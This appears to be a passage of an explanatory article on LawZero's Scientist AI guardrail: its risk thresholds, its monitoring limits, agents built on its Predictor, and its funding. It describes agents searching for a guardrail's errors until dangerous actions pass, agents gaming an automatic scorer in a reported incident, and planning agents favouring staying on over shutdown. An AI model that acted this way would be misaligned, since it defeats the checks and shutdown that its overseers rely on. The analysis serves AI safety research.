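Suppose the named harm is "damage to the company's data", and an agent proposes deleting some old backups. If backups count as the company's data, the risk is 90%. If they do not, it is 1%. A Predictor that gives the first reading a probability of 0.2 will estimate the risk as

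0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

Against a baseline of 1%, the excess is 3.13, so the scaffold blocks the deletion even though the Predictor assigns a higher probability to the harmless reading. If the description of a harm is vague, the scaffold will also block many harmless actions. It can't catch a harm that nobody thought to describe.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the threshold a normative choice that society should make. In practice, the choice may fall to whoever runs the guardrail. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article, describes the goal as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI, rather than to the few companies that build it. A business that deploys an agent loses money whenever the guardrail blocks a useful action, while other people may suffer the harm from a dangerous one, so the business has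 a reason to set the threshold too high.

Anyone who controls the code can also remove the guardrail. Bengio acknowledges this, and now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than an accidental loss of control. He wants a coalition of countries to govern the most powerful systems, so that no single company or government decides how people use them.

### When the checked agent looks for mistakes

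LawZero wants its guardrail to check the actions of other companies' agents, including Claude and Gemini. Developers already use monitors for this, usually a small classifier or a full-sized language model, and Bengio criticises both. A small classifier may be less capable than the agent, which could find its loopholes. A full-sized model is more capable but may have goals of its own, and Bengio compares it to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

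A Predictor without goals would avoid the second problem but not necessarily the first. Bengio expects the guardrail to need less computation than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about small monitors, unless predicting harm is much easier than planning it. A weaker judge could still be useful if developers built it differently from the agent, because the two would be less likely to share a goal.

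A greater difficulty is that a capable agent can search for the mistakes that every neural network makes. If developers train the agent by reinforcement learning and let it see which actions the guardrail rejected, it can learn which actions the guardrail will allow. Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest of this kind "hopeless" for the guardrail.

One defence is for the Predictor to estimate how wrong its answer might be, so that the scaffold can reject any action whose risk is too uncertain. This helps when the Predictor reports high uncertainty on unfamiliar questions, but not when it reports low uncertainty on a wrong answer. An extensive search will tend to find those cases.

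Bengio's main answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak points. But LawZero cannot do this for Claude or Gemini, because other companies train them. Those companies could at least keep the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's training and limit how often an agent may retry after a rejection. Limiting retries matters because OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to make an automatic scorer accept their answers.

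### Building an agent from the Predictor

Until 2026, Bengio mostly presented the Scientist AI as a system that would not act. In his interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 16 April 2026, he described how to make it into an agent. The Scientist AI estimates how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and a scaffold uses these estimates to choose an action.

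Suppose the owner of a data centre wants to cut its electricity bill by a tenth this month. The named harm is an outage, which has a 1% probability if the agent does nothing.

| Action | Chance of cutting the bill by a tenth | Chance of an outage | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate the supply contract | 30% | 1% | 0 |
| Move computing jobs to the night | 60% | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| Switch off the backup cooling | 95% | 30% | 3.75 |

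With a threshold of 1, the agent moves the jobs to the night. In the expected-utility formula, the Predictor supplies P and the owner supplies U. A saboteur could supply a different U and get an equally capable agent from the same Predictor, unless the guardrail prevented it.

Longer tasks have too many possible plans to check one by one. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. Bengio therefore proposes that the network also learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The same network would then indicate which action to take and estimate the probability of harm.

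The network would learn to act from records of what agents, including those built by other people, did and what happened next. Bengio contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which he blames for unintended goals. He also wants the policy to avoid actions whose risk the network cannot estimate reliably. Suppose two plans each have an estimated 1% risk of causing an outage, but the margin of error is 0.2 percentage points for the first and 20 for the second. An agent that relied on the upper end of each range would treat the second plan as having a 21% risk and reject it.

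### Whether the safety argument survives planning

Bengio says that the agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor. Its chance of achieving a harmful goal would be exponentially small, as long as the goal was too difficult for a network with random weights. The Predictor's safety theorem depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. Planning weakens this argument because a search can coordinate the errors.

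In the mental-health chatbot example, serious harm required the guardrail to clear 10,000 dangerous replies by mistake. With a 1% chance of each error, the probability was 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose the chatbot can try 1,000 dangerous replies at each of those points until one passes. If the errors are still independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The chance of this happening at all 10,000 points is about 65%. The guardrail is no less accurate than before, and its errors are still uncoordinated. Harming people also doesn't have to be the chatbot's goal. If its goal is to keep users talking and dangerous replies do that well, the search will find them.

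This calculation describes an agent that searches freely against a fixed guardrail, which Bengio's joint training is meant to prevent. The agent's safety would then depend heavily on how well that training works, and the rarity of coordinated errors would no longer be enough to keep it safe.

Planning can also bring back subgoals such as self-preservation. Bengio attributes these to reinforcement learning, but the argument for them applies to any system that picks actions by how well they serve a goal. An honest Predictor will give a higher probability of success if the agent stays on, so a scaffold that ranks actions by that probability will favour staying on, unless avoiding shutdown is one of the named harms. The advantage over present agents is that people could see and audit both the goal and the estimates.

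The definition of harm therefore has to withstand a search for ways around it. Bengio and colleagues write that producing such a definition would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They accept an imperfect definition for the Predictor because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and nothing in training optimises against it. This reasoning is much weaker for an agent that chooses plans by whether they pass the guardrail.

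LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July press release for the formal paper, excludes agents built on the Predictor from the safety case and describes them as a current research direction.

### Whether agents will win anyway

LawZero could avoid these problems by building only an adviser, but advisers may not be able to compete with agents. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons. Buyers will prefer a system that acts on its own, because having a person approve every step slows a system down. Agents should also be better even at the tasks that people give to tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how to use their computation.

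Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose one of a cable's 1,000 sections is broken, and a technician can test any joint to see whether the signal reaches it. By starting in the middle and halving the remaining length each time, the technician finds the break in at most ten tests. A technician who can only see results from randomly chosen joints needs about 1,500 tests on average.

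Bengio replies that predicting well from existing information and deciding what to find out next are separate problems, and that a good predictor helps with both. It can estimate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty. A test with a 50% chance of finding a signal yields one bit of information, while a test with a 90% chance yields 0.47 bits. A scaffold that always runs the most informative test will therefore start in the middle of the cable, as the technician does. It can also use the guardrail to check whether an experiment might hurt someone.

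This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor cannot choose its own data, but it means accepting much of Gwern's argument, because the complete system is an agent that seeks information. The remaining dispute is about how developers should train it. Reinforcement learning may keep an advantage here, because an agent that practises a task sees the results of its own mistakes, whereas records of other agents may not cover the situations it gets into. Bengio says the Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new experience into its weights, though he expects it to benefit from other laboratories' work on continual learning.

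Bengio does not expect training the Scientist AI to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size. It can use the same network designs, methods and raw text, with a different training objective and a different way of presenting the data. Bengio agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that adding an equally capable guardrail to an existing agent would roughly double the computing cost.

Running the system could take more computation. If an agent considers 20 actions and asks about the goal and the harm for each, it needs 40 estimates plus one for the baseline. Averaging each estimate over ten sets of statements from the Explainer brings the total to 410. Current agents also use a lot of computation to reason before they act, so only a direct comparison could show which approach uses more.

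Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable. He argues that its explanations must hold together like the steps of a proof, and that learning causes will help it cope when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it promised better performance. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both are plausible reasons for the lack of investment, but neither is evidence that the Scientist AI would perform better.

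Time may matter as much as cost. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin mentioned critics who think the Scientist AI could arrive too late, given how fast other systems are improving. He also said that many safety researchers prefer to fix existing systems because, if simple fixes could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, eliminating the remaining 10% chance would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that the two approaches are compatible, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable.

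### What LawZero has funded and built

LawZero launched in June 2025. Be Giant puts its initial philanthropic funding at $40 million, while in April 2026 Bengio put it at about US$35 million. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. The organisation was seeking money to grow to more than 200 staff.

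On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced the largest commitment so far. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) announced "up to" that amount, so the final sum could be smaller. The money will pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and dedicated computing capacity in Canada, through a partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

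Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions, which would have to come from companies, governments or large donors. The September commitment therefore pays for testing the idea, not for building a competitor to the leading models.

The formal paper of July 2026 reports no experiments with a Scientist AI and lists empirical validation as future work. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which suggests that any earlier versions were experimental. Neither source mentions a Scientist AI tested at scale.

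Bengio described two kinds of experiment in April. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. These models would be too small to compete with commercial systems, but the comparison would directly test the proposed training method.

The second would fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet been through reinforcement learning. LawZero would measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues and whether the model stays as capable. This is cheaper and could produce something useful sooner, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply. Bengio expects the first version of the guardrail to be "scrappy" and probably not to meet the theorem's conditions. The first Scientist AI that anyone uses may therefore lack the guarantee that distinguishes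 the design from other monitors.

Most of the open models LawZero tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the method had made a model less capable. To check whether it had, LawZero could give a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning and test both copies on new questions.
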